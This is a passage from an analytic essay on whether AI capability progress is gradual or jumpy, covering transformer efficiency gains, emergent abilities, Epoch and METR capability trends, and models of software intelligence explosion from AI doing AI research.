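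However well it works, gradient descent only changes the weights. It cannot replace one kind of network with another.

### Whether small steps can connect any two designs

In the discussion below *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis argues that small changes add up to something qualitatively new only when a search has a "general-purpose substrate", a common material that can take the form of anything in the search, with a path of useful intermediate forms between any two of them. He says that evolution has the genome and training has the weights, but technology has no equivalent. Nobody invented the aeroplane by gradually improving carriages, or the nuclear bomb by tinkering with TNT, and he thinks the move from simple neural networks to transformers was a similar break.

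He is too generous to evolution, because the intermediate forms are often worse, which was the problem Sewall Wright described. His point about technology is stronger. One reader replied that neural networks are a general-purpose substrate. That is a good reply about danger, because training could reach a dangerous ability in small steps without anyone changing the design, but it doesn't apply to an ability that the design cannot learn.

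A METR researcher replied that steady progress requires many separate sources of improvement, each of them small once the easy gains are gone, rather than a path between every pair of designs. Others pointed out that the transformer built on earlier designs. Translation programs had already used its central idea, attention, for three years. Attention lets a network pick out which other words matter to the one it is processing. Those who replied conceded at most one large step, from the previous leading design to the transformer. Even there, the record of loss over time shows no visible jump, only a possible change of slope.

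Ruthenis answered that a technology can develop gradually without developing from the previous best one. Cars developed gradually from earlier machines, not from the horses they replaced. He withdrew his claim that no continuous space of technologies exists, because the ideas people can conceive may form one. He still expects AGI to come from a line of research that is currently out of favour.

By then Ruthenis and the METR researcher agreed that new lineages often displace old ones. Ruthenis himself suggested that performance may still improve smoothly, because early prototypes are very bad and people adopt a new approach only once it is slightly better than the old one.

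This explains a lot about products, which customers can compare, but it is less reliable for AI research, where the prototype stage can be short. Neural translation programs, for example, overtook complex hand-built ones very quickly after 2014. The METR researcher thought a rival to the transformer might appear in 2027, overtake it in 2029, and then make progress 1.5 to 2 times as fast. Ruthenis's forecast of catastrophe within a year of the breakthrough would need progress closer to eight times as fast.

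### A few changes account for most of the measured gain

Researchers often measure progress in AI design by efficiency. A new method that reaches the same loss as an older one with a tenth of the computation is ten times as efficient. One widely used estimate is that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which improvements were responsible for that progress. They trained small transformers, undid one improvement at a time (an "ablation"), and measured how much more computation the model then needed. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

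They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the leading language networks before 2017, which read text in order and carry a running memory forward. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to training runs of 1.3×10²² operations, typical of notable models in 2023:

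| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total (on a logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

The second change corrected a 2020 rule that had led developers to make models too large for the amount of training text. The three gains multiply to about 3,360.

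Because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with computing power, one invention can look like years of steady progress. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) imagines a world in which developers switch to transformers in 2018 and never improve the design again. If the transformer's lead were ten times larger at 2025's scale than at 2018's, the usual way of measuring algorithmic progress would show a further tenfold gain over those seven years, even though the algorithms had not changed. The measured gain also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever-larger models whose efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not grow relative to ordinary transformers.

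A smooth efficiency trend is weak evidence that design progress comes in small steps, because steady growth in computing power can spread the benefit of one design breakthrough over a decade.

The exact shares are much less certain than the table suggests. The largest network in these experiments had 29 million weights, and a small error in the measured trend would become a large one when extrapolated to 2023 scale. Nobody has spent years learning how to scale up LSTMs, so the experiments may understate what LSTMs could do. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 estimate, although one critic cited in the paper thinks that estimate may be about ten times too high. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the lead author of the 22,000 estimate, mostly endorses the paper.

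### The many small steps since

After the transformer, progress in design looks much more gradual. Byrnes guesses that improvements to the core learning method have added about a factor of ten since 2018, or roughly 30% a year, though he admits he has never trained a language model. A critic in the comments lists many newer methods that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, one of which may alone be worth a factor of two. A co-author replied that these methods fall outside the period the paper covers, which ends in 2023.

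Patel and Han reached a similar conclusion by experiment. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with different combinations of the two. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes made it only 3.7 times as efficient. They caution that better recipes mattered mainly by making much larger training runs possible, and that careful selection of data may help large models less than small ones.

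The NanoGPT speedrun is the clearest example of progress by small steps. Since May 2024, entrants have competed to train a small language model with 124 million weights to a fixed loss as fast as possible. At one stage, 21 innovations had made training 15 times as fast, an average gain of about 14% each. The innovations affected nearly every part of training, and one gain of 9% came from updating a programming library. Returns have diminished, though. An analysis in the comments on Byrnes's essay implies that each doubling of the number of records cut training time by about 43% at first, and by about 31% after the twelfth record.

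This is hill climbing, and it has slowed but not stopped. But the contest could hardly have revealed a jump like the one from LSTMs to transformers, because it began with a transformer and its only goal is to reach a modest target faster.

The parts of a transformer also seem to depend on one another. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate effects of the changes they tested and predicted a 21.7-fold gain over LSTMs, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. As Byrnes notes, undoing one modern feature does more harm than its share of the harm from undoing them all, so the older and newer versions each seem to be sets of parts that work well together. In the NK model, that kind of dependence creates valleys. Data and design interact much less. In Patel and Han's experiments, adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores, so researchers can mostly improve one without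 disturbing the other.

### Ablations and mutations

*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) compares changes to AI designs with biological mutations. Spiro collected 935 ablations from 161 papers published between 2014 and 2024, and calculated how much each one changed the model's performance. Of the 568 that removed a whole component, 68% did harm, 19% made little difference and 13% helped. In the organisms he used for comparison, 1% to 6% of mutations help.

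Many of the effects were modest and a few were very large, a pattern similar overall to that in yeast and fruit flies. Spiro concludes that the shape of the landscape determines this pattern, whether the search is blind or directed by engineers.

If 13% of removals really helped, many published designs were not local optima even in the strictest sense, because a single deletion would have improved them. But that figure is doubtful. An AI model extracted 795 of the 935 entries from the papers, and 15.3% of those 795 were improvements, compared with none of the 140 that Spiro collected by hand. He attributes the difference to the hand-collected entries all being removals, whereas the others included substitutions. That doesn't explain the 13%, which also covers only removals. Some of the apparent improvements could be extraction errors, such as missing that a lower score was better.

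The biological evidence is weak too. Spiro had data on individual mutations for only two of the organisms and reconstructed the rest from published summaries. He also acknowledges that any complex modular machine might show a similar pattern. Above all, his data mostly come from removing parts of finished designs, which can show how much a design depends on its parts but not whether a few changes would produce a better one.

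### What Anthropic's figures add

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed more to recent growth in AI capability than larger training runs had. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his post, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single run. It would still need enormous computing power for experiments and for producing training data.

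A falling loss curve can't show how many separate improvements made it fall, but Anthropic's figures narrow the possibilities. Three successive Claude Sonnet models, released between June 2024 and February 2025, had the same pretraining loss of 0.279, while their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index rose from 130 to 140.5. As with OpenAI's o3, the gains must have come largely from later stages of training. Reasoning training is the obvious candidate for much of the industry's progress at that time, and one estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues equates it to a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, which would make it a single large step.

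Pretraining then improved quickly as well, with loss falling from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.225 in an unreleased model that November. Vladimir Nesov, in backslashN's thread, guesses that new pretraining methods introduced in 2026 are worth about a factor of three. That gain might come from one good idea or from half a dozen small ones.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes that laboratories often find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold, and very occasionally 10-fold. If these gains multiply, about 13 of the smallest equal one of the largest, so small steps could contribute as much as large ones if laboratories find enough of them.

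Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the extra communication between them reduces the share of their capacity it can use from 60% to 40%. If engineers restore that share to 60%, they can claim a 1.5-fold improvement, although they have only made the new chips work as well as the old ones did.

Recent gains most plausibly came from a few large changes, including reasoning training, and many small ones. Laboratories could have made all of these changes while keeping the transformer.

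### Is the transformer a local optimum?

The transformer is clearly the dominant design for language models by Anderson and Tushman's standard of more than half the market for four years. Amodei wrote in 2025, about eight years after its invention, that all of today's models used it. The transformer also fits Anderson and Tushman's finding that the breakthrough version never becomes the standard. Modern transformers, for example, keep track of word order differently from the original and use different internal functions. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four such changes, the model became less efficient, but its performance improved with scale at almost the same rate.

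A dominant design need not be a local optimum. The transformer, strictly speaking, isn't one, because small changes still improve it. But the search could still be stuck in practice if those changes now bring only minor gains and a very different design would be much better.

A design can keep improving with scale while a far better one is within reach, as the LSTM did. By 2016 researchers had found that many variations on the LSTM brought little benefit, and the transformer appeared a year later. Yet a 2017 study found that the loss of LSTM language models still fell predictably as the models grew. The predictable gains from enlarging transformers are therefore good evidence that transformers will keep improving, but poor evidence that no better design exists.

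Stalled returns would be one sign that the transformer had reached its limits. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that 2026 began another age of research, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Research did matter more in 2026, but the results so far do not suggest a stall. The flat loss at Anthropic between mid-2024 and early 2025 turned out not to be a ceiling. To be convincing, a stall would have to last for years at several laboratories while inputs grew, and show up in both pretraining loss and the abilities of finished models.

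The other sign would be a rival design that is worse at small scale but gains more from added computation. Suppose a new design is a quarter as efficient as the transformer in training runs of 10²⁰ operations, and its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. It would match the transformer at 10²² operations and be 16 times as efficient at 10²⁶, but a researcher who tested it only at 10²⁰ would reject it.

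Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) confirms that some real improvements help little or even hurt at small scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the past importance of such improvements as weak evidence against predicting future progress from past trends.

A rival like this would be hard for a small group to recognise but fairly easy for a large laboratory. A run of 10²² operations costs about a ten-thousandth as much as one of 10²⁶, and even two smaller tests would show the gap closing. The search is therefore less likely to get stuck for lack of computing power than because researchers give up too soon on an unfamiliar design. They needed years to learn how to scale transformers. If they test a rival with settings that suit transformers, it may scale badly, and they could abandon a better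 design.

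## Jumps and trends in the record of machine learning

Machine learning models have a public record of test scores. The record is short and the tests keep changing, but it is long enough to look for jumps in chess, image recognition and language.

### Chess and AlexNet

One of the two AI records that AI Impacts studied was the rating of the best chess program on a list kept by the Swedish Chess Computer Association. Between 1984 and 2018, it never jumped by as much as ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Chess ratings suit this purpose well because a given rating gap implies the same expected score at every level of play. A program rated 100 points above its opponent, for example, should take about 64% of the available points. However, the list omits DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and beat the best conventional program in 2017, because DeepMind never released it for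 others to rate.

In ImageNet, a yearly contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. The winner was wrong 28.2% of the time in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet cut this to 15.3%, while the runner-up, at 26.2%, did slightly worse than the previous year's winner. AlexNet's design was also new, at least for this contest, because it learned its own visual features, whereas earlier winners relied on features that people had designed by hand.

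The error rate had fallen by 2.4 percentage points in the year before AlexNet, which then cut it by 10.5. The jump is therefore

*10.5 ÷ 2.4 − 1 ≈ 3.4 years*

The jump is larger on other scales. It is 4.9 years if steady progress means cutting errors by the same percentage every year, and 7.1 years if it means adding the same amount every year to the number of photographs per mistake. AI Impacts tried all three scales and found no ten-year jump on any.

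That finding depends on very little data. Only two contests came before AlexNet, so the old trend is based on a single year of measured progress. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been 27.2% instead of 25.8%, the jump would be almost 11 years even on the simplest scale. AlexNet was clearly far ahead of the field, but the record is too short to show by how many years.

Progress also sped up afterwards. Errors fell by about 8.5% between the first two contests, and by about 38% a year from 2012 to 2015, when the winner was wrong 3.6% of the time.

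### Abilities that seem to appear from nowhere

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no arithmetic problems right, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. On a broad multiple-choice exam, models trained with up to about 10²² operations scored no better than chance, while those trained with a few dozen times as many did far better.

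These results challenge DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity more directly than a year of surprising progress would, because the apparent jumps were relative to inputs. Wei and colleagues plotted scores against the size of the model or training run.

A year later, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues traced much of the effect to all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the answer. The chance of full success is *p*¹⁰:

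| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a task has several steps, a model whose success rate on each step rises from 80% to 95% can go from usually failing the task to usually completing it. Someone who sees only the success rate for the whole task will think a new ability has appeared.

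Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit for nearly correct answers, and the sharp rise became smooth. They also found that small models that had seemed to score zero got a few sums right when the test was long enough. In a large public collection of language tests, more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence came from two scoring rules. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model ranked the correct option first. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

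This is good for forecasting but less reassuring about danger, because many harmful projects are all-or-nothing. An attacker who completes nine of the ten steps needed to break into a network usually gains nothing, so the right-hand column is what matters to the victim. Smooth progress on each step gives people a chance to see the danger coming, but only if somebody is measuring the steps.

Later work suggests that scoring doesn't fully explain the jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. On several tests, including school mathematics and the multiple-choice exam, models stayed at chance level until their loss fell below a threshold, and then began to improve. This also happened with scores that gave credit for being nearly right.

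Other researchers have tried to predict when an ability will appear. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes a successful forecast of how often the model would solve a set of programming problems, based on models that used at most a thousandth of its computing power. But OpenAI had chosen problems on which the smaller models already had some success. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale. In some cases they could then predict when it would appear in models without the extra training that used up to four times as much computing power. Because the computing power used in training runs has been growing four- or fivefold a year, this method gives a little under a year's notice, and only for tasks that somebody has thought to test.

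### The bend in 2024

Broad measures of capability average over many tasks, so one harshly scored task affects them less. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

The index also jumped slightly when the trend changed. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, against 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 12 weeks earlier. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 13 months, so o1-mini was about ten and a half months early. Epoch AI's 90% range for o1-mini's score is 133 to 138, which would make it three to 13 months early. A jump of that size is too small for AI Impacts to report. The faster trend that followed has added far more to the index than the jump did.

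The date of the acceleration is less certain than its existence. Epoch AI has also placed it in April 2024, before any reasoning model was public, with growth 90% faster afterward. The same analysis found that growth in METR's measure of task length sped up by 40%, but in October 2024.

Epoch AI tested eight candidate curves on four measures and found acceleration in all but WeirdML, a set of coding problems that allows only five attempts. It suggests that laboratories haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect most changes of slope.

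The three measures that did speed up depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best, so they are not really independent evidence. Epoch AI warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Laboratories now release models more often, which can make progress look faster if an analyst counts releases instead of days. Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, including one that avoids this problem, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

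### From five-hour tasks to a working week

METR's time horizons use a more natural unit. They measure how long tasks take a human expert, not how long the model works. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher who helped develop the method, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes.

METR's estimate of the doubling time has shortened from seven months to about three and a half, and forecasters who allowed for some acceleration still underestimated progress. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) describes a forecast she abandoned after seven weeks. In January 2026 she expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours. Cotra no longer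 found it plausible that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December.

It is almost impossible to say whether Opus 4.6 was a jump. Its estimated time horizon was 12 hours, 1.3 doublings above Opus 4.5's 4 hours and 50 minutes. That put it about seven months ahead of the trend of doubling every seven months, and two months ahead of the newer, faster trend. But METR's 95% range for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ignoring any error in the figure for Opus 4.5, the model could have been anywhere from two months behind the newer trend to nearly 11 months ahead of it.

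The range was so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. METR (2026) says in a progress report that most of the tasks behind its original estimates had taken people eight hours or less. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR places a model between the tasks it can do and the tasks it can't, so the set must include both. Only 19 software tasks in the set had estimated lengths above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

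Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks for METR's update in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could by then complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. Growth from 12 hours to a 40-hour week is about 1.7 doublings, which would take just over six months at that rate. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the growth looks much more like a steady exponential than a leap.

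The trend doesn't hold on some of the new tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations for METR, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Results from real work are also less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of their two-to-four-hour research tasks (measured by how long a person would take) without help. That was double the 23% in March, but it still implies a horizon of a few hours at most. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such figures with horizons extrapolated from Epoch AI's index, using an 80% success threshold. The extrapolated horizons were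 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

Naam's comparison is a strong reason not to read METR's hours literally. It counts less against the idea of steady progress, because success inside OpenAI is also rising quickly.

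A steady trend in task length could also lead to a sudden change in what AI can do. Cotra points out that people can rarely split a one-hour job between several workers, but they can usually split a year-long project into pieces of a few weeks each. If long projects could always be split this way, AI agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks might divide a project of any length among themselves. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because somebody has to understand the whole project well enough to divide it. If it did work for some kinds of project, the length of those that AI could complete would rise suddenly without any unusual improvement in the underlying models.

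### Two steep lines in 2026

The sharpest bend in 2026 was in OpenAI's pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains this measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The pretraining loss is the average over a long text. A model that always gave the right next word a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and at 60% the loss would be 0.51.

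Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that the prediction loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before. The typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next piece of text had been growing by about 2% a year, and has since grown by about 17% a year.

The factor of seven is high in large part because the old trend was so slow. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Even a modest gain therefore equals years of progress at the old rate. If loss fell at the new rate, a model that arrived three months after the last one would be about a year and a half ahead of the old trend.

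The measurements may also be unreliable. OpenAI tested 13 models on a single, fairly small set of its own code. It also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The tokenizer cuts text into pieces for the model to predict, and loss depends on how big those pieces are. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

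The loss curve Kaplan published for Anthropic bends less sharply. Loss fell 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast after April 2026 as before, depending on which earlier model is used as the starting point. This makes it less likely that the whole field found a way to improve pretraining sevenfold, and fits better with gw's suggestion that OpenAI was catching up after two years of trouble.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes models better. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose about half as fast as the best score among all open-weight reasoning models, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. Comparing loss across laboratories is harder still. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a developer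 could change its tokenizer or train models to predict several pieces of text at once. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have an infinite loss.

The other steep rise was on ARC-AGI-3, the version of Chollet's test in which a model has to explore small game-like environments and work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize reported at its launch in March 2026 that people could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup eight months later, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's review of that model.

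Scores rose similarly on earlier versions of the test. On the second version, o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and 18 months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%. On the first, language models improved from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, and o3 scored 75.7% that December. The jump from 5% to 75.7% was about 56 years ahead of the earlier trend of 1.25 points a year, well past AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

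The 56-year figure deserves little weight. Programs built specially for the ARC contest had already reached 55.5% in 2024, so o3 was much less surprising compared with the best earlier system of any kind. The designers also look for puzzles that people find easy and current models cannot do, so scores on every version start near zero and the trend is almost flat. Almost any real progress will then look like a huge jump.

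On a test like this, steady improvement produces an S-shaped curve. If a model's odds of success multiply by about 7.4 at each of three equal steps, a score of 1% becomes 7%, then 35%, then 80%. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 could have come from this kind of steady improvement. Over roughly the same eight months, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 158.6 to 174, which is about 13 months of progress at the usual rate. That is fast, but much smaller than the rise on ARC-AGI-3 from the bottom of the scale to near the top.

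### A ten-year bar for a fast technology

Epoch AI's newsletter reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, up from the previous record of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, 5 points is 4.3 months of progress. The size of the jump is that figure minus the time since GPT-6 Astra's release. If two months had passed, for example, the jump would be 2.3 months of progress.

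The answer changes a little with an earlier starting point. Claude Fable 5 held the record in June, at 162.5. Fable 5.2 scored 11.5 points higher five months later, nearly five months ahead of trend. But Epoch AI's 90% range for Fable 5 alone is 6.4 points wide, equal to more than five months of progress, so the lead is about as large as the uncertainty. GPT-6.2 Astra also roughly matched Fable 5.2 within days.

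No plausible new model could jump by ten years on this index:

| Measure | Trend | One year of progress | Ten years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed record before 1956 | 16 mph a year | 16 mph | 160 mph |
| Epoch AI's index since September 2024 | 14 points a year | The gap between GPT-4o and o1 | Nearly three times the gap between GPT-3.5 and Claude Fable 5 |
| METR's time horizon since 2024 | Doubling every 3.5 months | From one-hour tasks to 11-hour tasks | From one-hour tasks to about ten million years of one person's work |

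In a single year, chatbots went from answering straight away to being able to reason through hard mathematics. The absence of jumps equal to ten years of progress on broad measures of AI is therefore not very reassuring.

A threshold of one year would be more useful. AlexNet would pass it, and o1-mini would just miss it. A much lower threshold wouldn't work with current data, because the measurement error on Epoch AI's index is equivalent to several months in either direction.

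It is also hard to tell a jump from a change of slope when both may have happened. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's progress had sped up, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a forum comment in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of scores on Anthropic's own version of the index. A one-off jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fitted the points quite well. The graph has too few models to show how much of the gain came from the jump and how much from the steeper slope.

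### Scales without natural units

A mile per hour means the same thing at any speed, but a point on a capability index has no such meaning. For its mathematics index, Epoch AI assumes that a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

*1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))*

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. On a standard question, where *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, abilities of 0, 1 and 2 give success rates of 50%, 73% and 88%. Epoch AI then rescales ability so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as they do on its main index. One point is therefore a twentieth of the difference in ability between those two models, and nobody knows whether the next 20 points represent an equally large improvement.

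Changing the scale could make the 2024 bend disappear. If every gap below the best score of September 2024 were 14 ÷ 6 times as wide, progress before that date would also run at 14 points a year. Every model would keep its rank, and the graph would show a straight line. AlexNet's jump also grew from 3.4 years to 7.1 when the same three error rates were put on a different scale.

Comparing laboratories can help show whether an apparent acceleration is only a product of the scale used to measure it. nostalgebraist found that OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, while Anthropic's passed through the same range of scores at a steady pace and sped up only in late 2025, at a much higher level. Adjusting the scale to make OpenAI's progress look steady would therefore create a false slowdown in Anthropic's. If both accelerations are real, no choice of scale can remove both, and at least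 one of the laboratories did start to improve faster.

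## Whether AI that does AI research turns gradual progress into a leap

If Anthropic's models really have begun to improve faster, part of the reason may be that AI now does some of the research. Better AI can do more research, which leads to better AI. Yudkowsky called this loop recursion, and most people now call it recursive self-improvement. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham point out that people use this term for anything from slight feedback to runaway growth.

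Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines an extreme case, in which AI does all the work of improving AI software while the number and quality of chips stay fixed. Software here means everything except the chips, including network designs, training methods, data and the tools around a model.

### The growth equation

Suppose AI systems that do AI research find a way to run themselves with half the computing power. The same chips can then run twice as many of them, and this larger workforce looks for the next improvement. But that improvement will be harder to find, because researchers tend to make the easy ones first. Progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

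Forethought and Google DeepMind's safety plan both use a standard economic model of this process:

*growth rate of software = c × (research effort)^λ ÷ (software level)^β*

Here *c* is a constant, *λ* is the return to research effort, and *β* is the rate at which ideas get harder to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, research effort is proportional to the software level, so the equation becomes

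*growth rate of software = c × (software level)^(λ − β)*

Growth therefore speeds up if the ratio *r = λ ÷ β* is above 1. This ratio is the number of times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

Forethought works through examples in which the first doubling takes a month:

| Doubling | Days needed if *r* = 0.7 | Days needed if *r* = 1 | Days needed if *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
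| First | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 41 | 30 | 19 |
| Third | 55 | 30 | 12 |
| Fourth | 74 | 30 | 7.6 |
| Fifth | 100 | 30 | 4.8 |
| All five | About 300 | About 150 | About 74 |

When *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so progress slows. When *r* is 3, each takes 63% as long as the last, and in the model, software becomes infinitely good after about 82 days. Real software would approach some physical limit first, with *r* falling below 1 along the way, but nobody knows how far above human ability that limit is.

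Progress can be rapid even while it is slowing down. With an *r* of 0.7, software becomes 32 times better in 300 days. Forethought thinks this roughly matches a year of recent progress from better software, better chips and higher spending combined, except that it would start from AI that could already do AI research by itself.

The one-month starting point is a guess. Forethought estimated in 2025 that software efficiency was doubling about every six months. It expects full automation to shorten the doubling time to a month or two, because the computing power that trains a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But the first systems to fully automate the research might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thinking, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

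### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the work, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Forethought relies mainly on estimates by Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | About 0.83 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed to learn a task) | 1.6 |
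| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but not convincingly. The 90% range for image recognition runs from 0.8 to 2.4, and even that range assumes the number of researchers in a field is a good measure of research effort. None of the five fields is language modelling, although Epoch AI's preliminary work suggested that *r* was at least as high there as in image recognition.

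Forethought raised its estimate for AI research to 1–4, because better training, better tools and faster models multiply one another's effects. It then lowered the range to 0.5–2, because all the historical data come from years when computing power was growing. Growth would speed up at the top of that range and fade at the bottom, so the equation is more useful for showing what to measure than for predicting what will happen.

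### Computing power for experiments

The equation's main weakness is that it has no separate term for experiments. If researchers on a typical AI project spend half their time thinking and programming and half waiting for training runs, AI that did the thinking and programming instantly would only double the pace.

Growth in computing power may also have made past discoveries possible, by giving researchers a new set of easy improvements to find each time laboratories could train larger models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with scale, so a laboratory with a fixed set of chips might never have noticed how good the transformer was.

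Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI researchers could catch bugs before a run starts, stop unpromising runs early, and infer the results of large runs from small ones. Training time need not stop the process either. If training became 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could cut each run to a third of its length and still train with the equivalent of ten times as much computation.

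This reply is convincing for improvements that show up in small tests, but less so for those that appear only at large scale. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. Two versions of its model gave conflicting answers.

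In practice, companies would keep buying chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which higher output funds more research. In one simple simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years, which is much slower than Forethought's 82 days.

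### What laboratories measured in 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside study of research automation so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR's main measurement compares how fast scores rose on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index before and after October 2025.

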